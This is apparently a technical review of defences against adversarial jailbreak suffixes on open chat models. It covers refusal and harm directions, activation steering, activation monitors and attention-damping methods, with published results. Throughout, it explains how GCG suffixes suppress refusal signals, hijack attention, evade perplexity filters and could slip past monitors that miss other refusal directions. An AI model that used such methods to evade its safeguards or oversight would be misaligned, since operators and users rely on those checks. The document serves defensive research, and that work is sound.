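# Defending language models against adversarial suffixes by steering or monitoring their activations

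## Adversarial suffixes, activations and concept directions

A chat model such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma answers ordinary requests and typically declines harmful ones, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Developers train this behaviour in a second stage, after the model has learned to predict text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning on instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. The string usually looks like gibberish to a human reader because an automated search picked its parts for their effect on the model, not for their meaning.

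*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard method of searching for adversarial suffixes. GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing instead of refusing. The attacker needs the weights of the model used in the search, but the resulting suffixes can also work on other models. Suffixes found on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, also drew prohibited content from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reported that the original attack used 513,000 model evaluations and noted that attacks on image classifiers take five to six orders of magnitude less compute.

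Suffixes also vary widely in strength. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, generated 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Because a search can generate thousands of new suffixes, a blocklist of known ones is nearly useless, so a defence has to recognise something the suffixes have in common.

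### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gemma-3-4b-it, one of the models on which *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a detector for malicious prompts, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

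No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result, so each token carries a running sum through the model. This sum is the residual stream, and the usual account of it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, if $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

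$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The first addition comes from attention, which draws only on the token itself and the tokens before it. Attention is the only step at which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The second addition comes from a small network (the MLP) that treats each token separately. Since everything goes into one sum, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, some layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. A defender can read the sum halfway through the stack to get a partial result before the model has produced a word, or change the sum at one layer to change the input of every layer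 after it.

The designer of a defence must also choose where in the prompt to read activations. Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, with a marker before it that opens the user's turn and a few tokens after it that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. A suffix sits at the end of the request, so these closing tokens come after it. The activation at the last of them can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the first token of the answer. Most activation-based defences read the activation at this position.

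There is good evidence that these tokens matter for refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that omitting the template tokens after a harmful instruction lowers the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple linear rule separated harmful from harmless content using activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. Azov and colleagues found that the last token gave better detection than an average over all tokens in three of four settings, so the choice between them has to be tested empirically.

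### Concept directions

An activation of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A concept direction is a vector in that space along which activations differ depending on whether a concept is present. For example, if harmful and harmless requests produce activations in different regions, the vector from one region to the other is a concept direction for harmfulness. The refusal direction separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers, and in this report it always points towards refusal.

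The simplest way to estimate it is the difference in means. Take $n_R$ prompts that the model refuses and $n_A$ that it answers, record the activation $x$ at one fixed layer and token position for each, average the two groups, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{\text{refused}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{\text{answered}} x, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Dividing the vector by its length gives $\hat r$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This split is close to one between refused and answered requests, because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. They computed one difference for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction, then tested these candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and chose one.

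A difference between two averages could merely correlate with refusal, so Arditi and colleagues also intervened on it. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector to the activations led the models to refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal, but it is less clear what it represents. The researchers use "refusal direction" as a functional label and allow that the vector may stand for harm or danger. They also warn that the finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

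Two quantities measure how strongly an activation $x$ expresses a direction with unit vector $\hat r$. The projection, $x \cdot \hat r$, is how far the activation extends along the direction. The cosine similarity, $x \cdot \hat r / \lVert x \rVert$, divides the projection by the activation's length. It always lies between −1 and 1, so it suits comparisons between layers where activations differ in size.

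An invented example in three dimensions illustrates the direction and the projection. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1, 0) for refused prompts and (0, 1, 0) for answered ones. The difference is (2, 0, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is (1, 0, 0). The projection of any activation onto this direction is its first coordinate.

| Invented activation | Coordinates | Projection | Cosine similarity |
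|---|---|---|---|
| Average refused prompt | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |
| Average answered prompt | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A harmful request | (1.8, 0.9, 0.4) | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| The same request with a suffix | (0.3, 1.1, 1.6) | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The suffix has moved the request from the refused side to the answered side. A rule that flags every projection above 1 would catch the plain request and miss the attacked one. The attacked prompt still differs from a harmless one, because its third coordinate is 1.6, while both averages have 0 there. A defence could push the first coordinate back up or check the third for unusual values. Arditi and colleagues observed this kind of fall along the refusal direction for one suffix on one small model.

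### Steering and monitoring

Steering changes activations during the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token. The simplest form adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. In the toy example, adding 1.5 along the refusal direction would bring the attacked request back to 1.8. A monitor reads activations without changing them and flags the prompt or the response. Many monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on activations. The SALLIE detector instead compares a prompt's last-token activation with stored activations from labelled prompts. At each of several layers, it finds the nearest neighbours and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold, before the model generates anything.

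When a monitor wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the operator can still choose whether to block it, log it or check it again, whereas mistaken steering gives the user a worse answer. Some designs combine the two methods. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) first detects jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round safety training, and steers the model only on the prompts it has flagged. Both methods require access to the model's activations, so a business that rents a closed model through an ordinary API cannot use them.

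That is a heavy requirement compared with a filter that reads only the text. Such a filter at first seemed sufficient against GCG. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores very high. Jain and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. At most 1% of GCG prompts got past it on any of five open models. When the researchers had the attack optimize for both low perplexity and compliance, the search methods of that time could not achieve both well.

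On average, the filter flagged about 6% of harmless instructions when it scored the whole prompt and about 9% when it scored short windows of text. Jain and colleagues judged these rates untenable for a system that simply drops flagged queries. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity, so the filter would flag programmers' prompts more often than most.

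Adversarial suffixes also no longer need to be gibberish. The suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a median perplexity of 23, against 29,885 for GCG's, and they pass filters tuned to catch GCG. The high perplexity was a by-product of GCG's search method. Any working suffix still has to change the model's computation so that it leads to compliance instead of refusal, which is the main reason for looking at activations. But Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier defences, including some built on hidden representations, for also relying on surface patterns, and an attacker who can compute the activations can search for a suffix that keeps them looking ordinary.

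### Measures of success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, and it depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG against Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests and scored the attack in three ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an ASR of 34%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 4%, and a language model following a published scoring guide gave 18%.

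ASR also depends on the number of tries, because it is commonly the share of requests for which at least one of the attacker's attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack, 100 times each. The model counted as broken on every request under keyword matching, and on half of them under the scoring guide. The ASR in a defence paper that reports one answer per prompt is therefore not comparable with the ASR in one that allows many.

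The scoring guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had noticed that many celebrated jailbreaks produced answers that were vague or incoherent, and so of no use to an attacker. Their score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

StrongREJECT's grader rates how specific and how convincing an answer is from 1 to 5, then rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, as does an empty answer that never refuses. On 1,361 responses that people had also graded, its score was off by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for string matching for refusals. This difference matters when judging steering because steering can garble a model's output, which string matching would count as a successful attack but StrongREJECT would score zero.

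Converting StrongREJECT scores into a success rate requires a cut-off, and papers choose different ones. An answer marked 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues would count this as a success because it is above 0.5, but Ben-Tov and colleagues require at least 0.65. They would call it borderline, as they do all scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

A defense can also cause over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues give an example from Gemma 7B. Asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, the unmodified model listed them, but with the refusal direction added to its activations, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. For a monitor, the equivalent measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags. A low attack success rate is weak evidence of a good defense unless it is reported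 with the over-refusal or false positive rate, because a model that refuses every request also has an attack success rate of zero.

Finally, any result depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and activations and, in the strongest tests, the defence's directions, layers and thresholds. In a gray-box test, key parts of the system stay secret. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. That argument is fair for open models but weaker for closed ones, where an attacker may learn or guess how the defence works without getting the weights, and can prepare suffixes on an open model.

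## What a suffix does to the refusal and harm signals

The fall along the refusal direction in the toy example is based on a real measurement. Arditi and colleagues studied Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model, and a single adversarial suffix that worked on it for many requests. They picked 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings were a control, because any text added to the end of a prompt might change the activations. The researchers also ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answered. For every run, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction at each layer.

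The similarity was high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with the random strings. The adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level of the harmless instructions, partly by drawing attention away from the harmful words of the request.

Testing one suffix on one model of 1.8 billion parameters provides weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers list this among their limitations. In this experiment, they also only observed the activations without changing them. The refusal signal was low when the model complied, but other effects of the suffix could have mattered just as much.

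### More suffixes, models and attacks

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the comparison with many suffixes on several models. For each model, the three least successful suffixes reduced the similarity with the refusal direction only marginally, while the three most successful reduced it substantially. This is better evidence than a single suffix can give because it links the size of the reduction to the attack's success. In the study's statistical analysis, a suffix was more likely to work on a new request if it pushed activations further away from refusal, and also if it changed them at right angles to the refusal direction, as the third coordinate did in the toy example. Reducing the refusal signal is therefore a large part of what a suffix does, but probably not all of it.

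The fall is not peculiar to suffixes either. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared four attacks on three chat models, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The attacks were GCG; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm; and a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they kept the prompts that had worked and averaged the change in the last token's activation:

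$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{requests}} \left(x_{\text{attacked}} - x_{\text{plain}}\right).$$

They then computed the cosine similarity between $s$ and the negated refusal direction. In all but the earliest layers, the four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction far more than expected from the random baseline.

Yu and colleagues followed this with an intervention. They took the successful attack prompts and, during the forward pass, reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests:

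$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r + m\,\hat r,$$

where $m$ is the average projection of the plain harmful requests. In the toy example, this would change the attacked request from (0.3, 1.1, 1.6) to (2, 1.1, 1.6) and leave the other two coordinates alone. The reset all but disabled the four attacks, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the text.

None of the four attacks worked well while the refusal component was at its usual level, which is encouraging for steering. This result is weaker evidence about how the attacks work. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it would probably stop an attack whatever else the attack had done.

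In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) split activations into smaller pieces using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector is called a feature, and researchers can often connect it with a recognisable topic or behaviour. Yeo and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama mattered in every category, and the researchers labelled these "refusal features". They labelled the features that mattered in only some categories "harm features".

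Reversing the harm features and amplifying them threefold lowered the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing 100 times as many random features lowered them by only 5% and 19%. In both models, then, the refusal features depend on the harm features, and an attack could in principle act on either group.

GCG did not work on either model, so the researchers used AdvSuffixes, a set of readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. The full suffix lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. This agrees with the earlier studies, but it is evidence about persuasive framing as much as about optimised strings, because a word such as "fictional", unlike most GCG suffixes, has a meaning that bears on whether to answer.

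*From Stories to Features* (2026) used a faster version of GCG on newer models and compared the activation at the last template token with and without the suffix. Across models, the suffixes moved activations towards features that the researchers had labelled harmful-content generation and secret disclosure, among others. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, but the shifts suggest that the activations of an attacked prompt still differ from those of a harmless one in ways that a monitor might use.

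### Whether the harm signal falls as well

To refuse a request, a model has to compute something about the request's content, such as whether it is harmful, and something about how to respond. These may be separate signals, and a defender needs to know which of them a suffix lowers. If the suffix lowers only the refusal signal, a monitor can still use the harm signal to flag the prompt, even though the model is about to comply. If it lowers both, the prompt resembles a harmless one on both signals, and the monitor has to look for traces of the attack itself.

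Early accounts disagree on whether an attack stops the model from detecting harm in a request. Yu and colleagues treat the refusal feature as a measure of how harmful the input appears to the model, so on their account an attack works by making the request seem benign. Zhang and colleagues, who built the JBShield defence, argue that the model still detects the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that a second signal, which they call the jailbreak concept, overrides it. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier representation engineering study by Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

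To make their argument, Zhang and colleagues looked at which words best matched the difference between harmful and benign prompts. They subtracted the activations of benign prompts from those of harmful prompts, extracted the main direction of the differences, and multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words. At layer 24 of Mistral 7B, the best-matching words for plain harmful requests were "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". With GCG prompts in place of the plain harmful requests, they were "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "warn".

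The match is striking, but it shows only the direction of the difference, because the method scales every difference to length 1. Suppose a suffix moved a request in the toy example from (2, 1, 0) to (0.3, 1, 0). The difference from the average answered prompt would shrink from (2, 0, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0), but the method would give the same direction and the same words. The harm signal could therefore have fallen a lot without changing the readout. The evidence for an overriding signal is also uneven. For several other attacks, the jailbreak concept gave words such as "sure" and "yes", but for GCG it gave "CHANT", "Subject", "plaat" and "bekan", which are hard to interpret as a tendency to comply.

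*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a way to reconcile the accounts. It compares activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the template that follows it. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, it uses harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the end of the user's message, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, whereas at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused. This held for Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, although in Llama 2 the switch to grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

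The researchers then calculated a difference in means at each position, which gave them a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, with refusal rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. To separate their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request and the refusal direction affects its reply.

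For jailbreaks, the researchers scored each prompt by comparing its activations at the end of the user's message with the averages for harmful and harmless requests, over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\right)-\cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right].$$

The researchers computed a refusal score in the same way at the end of the template. GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates generally drove the refusal score below zero, but the harm score often stayed high. They turned the harm score into a monitor, Latent Guard, which flags any prompt that scores above zero. They tested it on prompts that had jailbroken each model and on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. The table gives the percentage of prompts Latent Guard classified correctly.

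| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 |

At least 91% of the successful GCG prompts still had a positive harm score. This is the most direct support for the view that suffixes lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, did about as well on these prompts, at 98 to 100%, so the harm signal gave no clear advantage over a text classifier. However, Latent Guard, which uses the harm signal, doesn't require running a second model.

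These results do not include harmless requests with GCG suffixes attached, however, so they cannot rule out that gibberish alone raises the harm score. The researchers also found that the monitor can fail on kinds of request that were missing from its calibration set.

The separation explains much of the earlier disagreement. Arditi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues took their readings after the request, just before the model answers. A lower reading there can mean that the model is going to comply, but not necessarily that its harm signal has fallen. The separation does not fully explain JBShield's result, because Zhang and colleagues also used the last token and still found words about danger. The two signals may overlap more than a clean split by position suggests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* allows for this, describing its work as an existence proof, and it tests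 no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Some harm signal probably also survives a suffix because of how attention works. Attention only draws on earlier tokens, so text at the end of a prompt cannot change what the model computed about harm while processing the request before it. The suffix can change how much of that information reaches later tokens, including the ones from which the model begins its answer. A monitor that reads only those later tokens could miss a signal that is still strong a few words earlier, though the defender does not know in advance where the request stops and the suffix starts.

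Attacks that rewrite the request have no such limit, and the evidence that they lower the harm signal is stronger. The persuasion prompts in the table disguise a harmful request as a reasonable one, and on Llama 2 more than half of them got past the harm score. Yeo and colleagues compared paraphrased requests that had jailbroken a model with plainly worded versions that it refused. The paraphrases lowered Gemma's refusal features by 73% and its harm features by 49%. In Llama the reductions were 40% and 10%.

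*HARC* (2026) describes three patterns among attacks that do not use optimised suffixes. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowers both, and its prompts end up close to benign ones. PAIR makes the harm signal negative while raising the refusal signal. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moved activations against refusal. The conflict may be because their refusal feature contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, so a drop in the harm signal would also look like a drop in refusal.

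*HARC* also reports that both signals recovered strongly for DAN and PAIR once the model was producing its answer, but only to a moderate level for CodeAttack. A monitor that misses an attack in the prompt may therefore still catch it during the response, although by then the model has started to comply.

On this evidence, GCG suffixes seem to sharply reduce the refusal signal in small open models but leave the harm signal mostly intact. Monitoring the harm signal is therefore a reasonable defence against suffixes found without knowledge of the monitor.

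### One refusal direction or many

All of this assumes that refusal has a single direction to measure. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough to control refusal in 13 models, but that does not rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for a vector with the effects they wanted. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged. They then extended the search from one vector to a set of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights has the same effects:

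$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

This region is called a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and the larger Qwen models appeared to support more dimensions than the smaller ones.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Erasing one refusal direction often weakened a perpendicular one in the activations of later layers, because the layers in between had mixed the two. The researchers therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass only if erasing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. Several directions came close to passing this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four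 of them together jailbroke the model more often than erasing the difference-in-means direction did.

An attacker can also reach these directions through the prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that would both make the model agree and reduce its activation along one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced that activation and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attack might therefore be able to leave the usual refusal direction looking normal, but the experiment does not show this. The search still included GCG's ordinary objective, so the suffixes may have reduced activation along the usual direction too. The researchers also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

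*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal of harmful requests but also of harmless ones. Features from a sparse autoencoder may explain this, since the categories shared a core set of refusal features and differed in others that shaped the style of the refusal. Yeo and colleagues similarly found a small set of features common to their seven categories.

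Because of this shared core, a defender who uses steering doesn't need a separate vector for every kind of refusal, but switching to a different category's vector is also unlikely to avoid the over-refusal that steering causes. How the vector is estimated may matter more. On XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent gave a better trade-off than the difference in means.

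Monitors are more vulnerable because an attack can work through a direction that the monitor does not measure. A harm monitor calibrated on a few kinds of harm may also miss others, even when no suffix is present. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence in Qwen2 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

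## How a suffix captures attention, and how damping attention weakens it

A suffix can affect later tokens only through attention, so the loss of the refusal signal at the end of the template must begin there. A defender could therefore try to weaken the suffix's effect on attention, without measuring refusal or harm.

### How attention moves information

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's activation by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including $i$:

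$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The result, $a_{ij}$, is the attention score that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The scores in each row are positive and add up to 1, so the earlier tokens compete for a fixed amount of attention. If a suffix token draws more of it, less is left for everything else, including the harmful words of the request.

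The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these scores. With $h$ numbering the heads and $W^{h}$ standing for the matrix that converts a head's output back to the size of the residual stream, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

$$c_{j \to i} = \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h} v^{h}_j, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{j \to i}.$$

Attention adds the total $y_i$ to token $i$'s residual stream at that layer. A token with a high attention score can still contribute little to $y_i$ if its value vector is short or if other tokens' contributions cancel it out.

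### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to know how much of the information that reaches the template tokens comes from the suffix and how much from the request. Their dominance score compares the contribution of a group of tokens with the total that attention adds. It counts only the part of the contribution that points the same way as the total. Expressed as a share, the dominance of a group $T$ over template token $i$ is

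$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in T} c_{j \to i}\right) \cdot y_i}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2}.$$

The shares of all the groups add up to 1, and a group that pushes against the total has a negative share.

We can extend the toy example to show this. Its first coordinate is the refusal direction, and the figures below are invented contributions to one template token at one layer.

| Source | Contribution | Dominance |
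|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (0.4, 0, 0) | 0.02 |
| Suffix | (−0.2, 0.6, 1.6) | 0.93 |
| Template tokens | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.05 |
| Total | (0.2, 0.8, 1.6) | 1 |

The request still pushes the template token towards refusal, but the suffix pushes it away from refusal and adds much larger amounts in other directions. Almost everything the template token receives at this layer comes from the suffix.

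Ben-Tov and colleagues found this pattern in real GCG attacks. The suffix dominated what reached the template tokens to an unusual degree, and the harmful instruction's share shrank. They call this hijacking. Hijacking also helps explain why suffixes differ so much in strength, since the suffixes that worked on more instructions hijacked more strongly. The reason may be that a suffix that crowds out the request depends less on what the request says.

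### Cutting the path from the suffix

To test whether the attack needs the suffix's large share of attention, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a knockout, which blocks attention from one group of tokens to another and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. When they cut the path from the suffix to the template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of them failed.

The template tokens come between the suffix and the answer, so a suffix can influence the answer in only two ways. It can change the template tokens, which then influence the answer, or the answer's tokens can attend to the suffix directly. The knockout blocked only the first, so its result implies that direct attention to the suffix is almost never enough for a jailbreak. The researchers call the mechanism shallow because it depends on the few tokens just before the answer begins.

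The knockout shows that GCG suffixes need this path. It is weaker evidence that they need to dominate it, because removing a suffix's whole contribution would also stop an attack that relied on a small but well-aimed contribution. Suffixes that dominate more also work on more instructions, which supports the stronger claim, but this is only a correlation. A defender can't use the knockout directly, because they don't know where the request ends and the suffix begins.

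### Attention to the request during an attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied the same question by measuring attention to the harmful request. Their "attention rate" is the total attention from the prompt's last token to the request, divided by the attention the request gets when it stands alone. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, with 60-token suffixes and 2,000 search steps, against four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

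The attention rate dropped during the search in all four models. In Gemma 2 9B, the median over layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Any added text takes some attention away from the request because the scores must add up to 1, which probably explains the starting value of 0.8. The suffix was the same length at the end, so the further fall to 0.3 comes from the choice of tokens.

Hu and colleagues also took finished attack prompts and replaced random parts of the added text with the letter "x", masking all, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of it. As more of the original text remained, attack success rose and the attention rate fell. The pattern also held for AutoDAN and for an attack that places a series of invented conversations before the request. Because masking damages every aspect of an attack at once, this shows that the attention rate and attack success are correlated, but not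 that one causes the other.

The attention rate is a cruder measure than the dominance score. It counts every head equally and ignores the value vectors, so it doesn't show whether the lost attention carried information relevant to refusal. But it separately supports the basic finding on larger models.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) connects attention capture with the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than others from the tokens after it. Punctuation marks and the marker that opens a text are often sinks, and the paper reports that suffix tokens are prone to become sinks too. Reducing the influence of these suffix sinks lowered attack success by 84% in the best case, though the typical reduction was smaller. The paper attributes the effect to changes that the sinks make along the refusal direction, which build up over the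 layers and suppress the refusal signal. This evidence comes from interventions on several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

Attention capture does not explain every optimised attack. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) confirms that suffixes capture attention in later layers, but it also reports successful attacks with a different layout. In those attacks, attention at most layers stayed mainly on the request.

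### Damping the strongest contributions

The defence that Ben-Tov and colleagues built, hijacking suppression, is a softer version of the knockout that does not need to locate the suffix. It has three steps:

1. Take every contribution from a token in the user's message to one of the template tokens after it.
2. Rank these contributions by attention score.
3. Multiply the top 1% by 0.1 and leave the others as they are.

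Suppose a message has 50 tokens, four template tokens follow it, and the model has 20 layers with 10 heads each. There are then 50 × 4 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 contributions, and the defence would shrink 400 of them. Many of those 400 should come from the suffix if there is one and it has captured attention. The defence applies the same rule to every prompt, so it still shrinks 400 contributions when there is no suffix.

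In the toy example, suppose the suffix's entire contribution is in the top 1%. Damping shrinks it from (−0.2, 0.6, 1.6) to (−0.02, 0.06, 0.16), and the total becomes (0.38, 0.26, 0.16). The suffix's dominance falls from 0.93 to 0.14, and the request's rises from 0.02 to 0.64. The first coordinate of the total almost doubles, from 0.2 to 0.38, so the template token moves towards refusal even though the defence never used the refusal direction.

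Damping attention is easier to set up than steering along a direction, because the defender needs no labelled harmful and harmless prompts to estimate a vector. The defender sets only two numbers, the share of contributions to shrink and the factor to shrink them by. Damping also does not add a fixed push towards refusal, which should limit over-refusal. But it depends on the model's own refusal training, so it does not help if the model would have answered the request without a suffix.

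Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on 1,500 attack prompts and three open models. About 60% of the prompts succeeded against each undefended model.

| Model | Attack success with suppression | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9.3% | about 6.4 times |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.3% | about 3.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | about 2.5 times |

Ben-Tov and colleagues claim in the paper's text that the method reduces attack success by 2.5 to 10 times, but these figures support a range of about 2.5 to 6.4. In the abstract of the version published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, they claim more cautiously that the method at least halves attack success, which is true for all three models.

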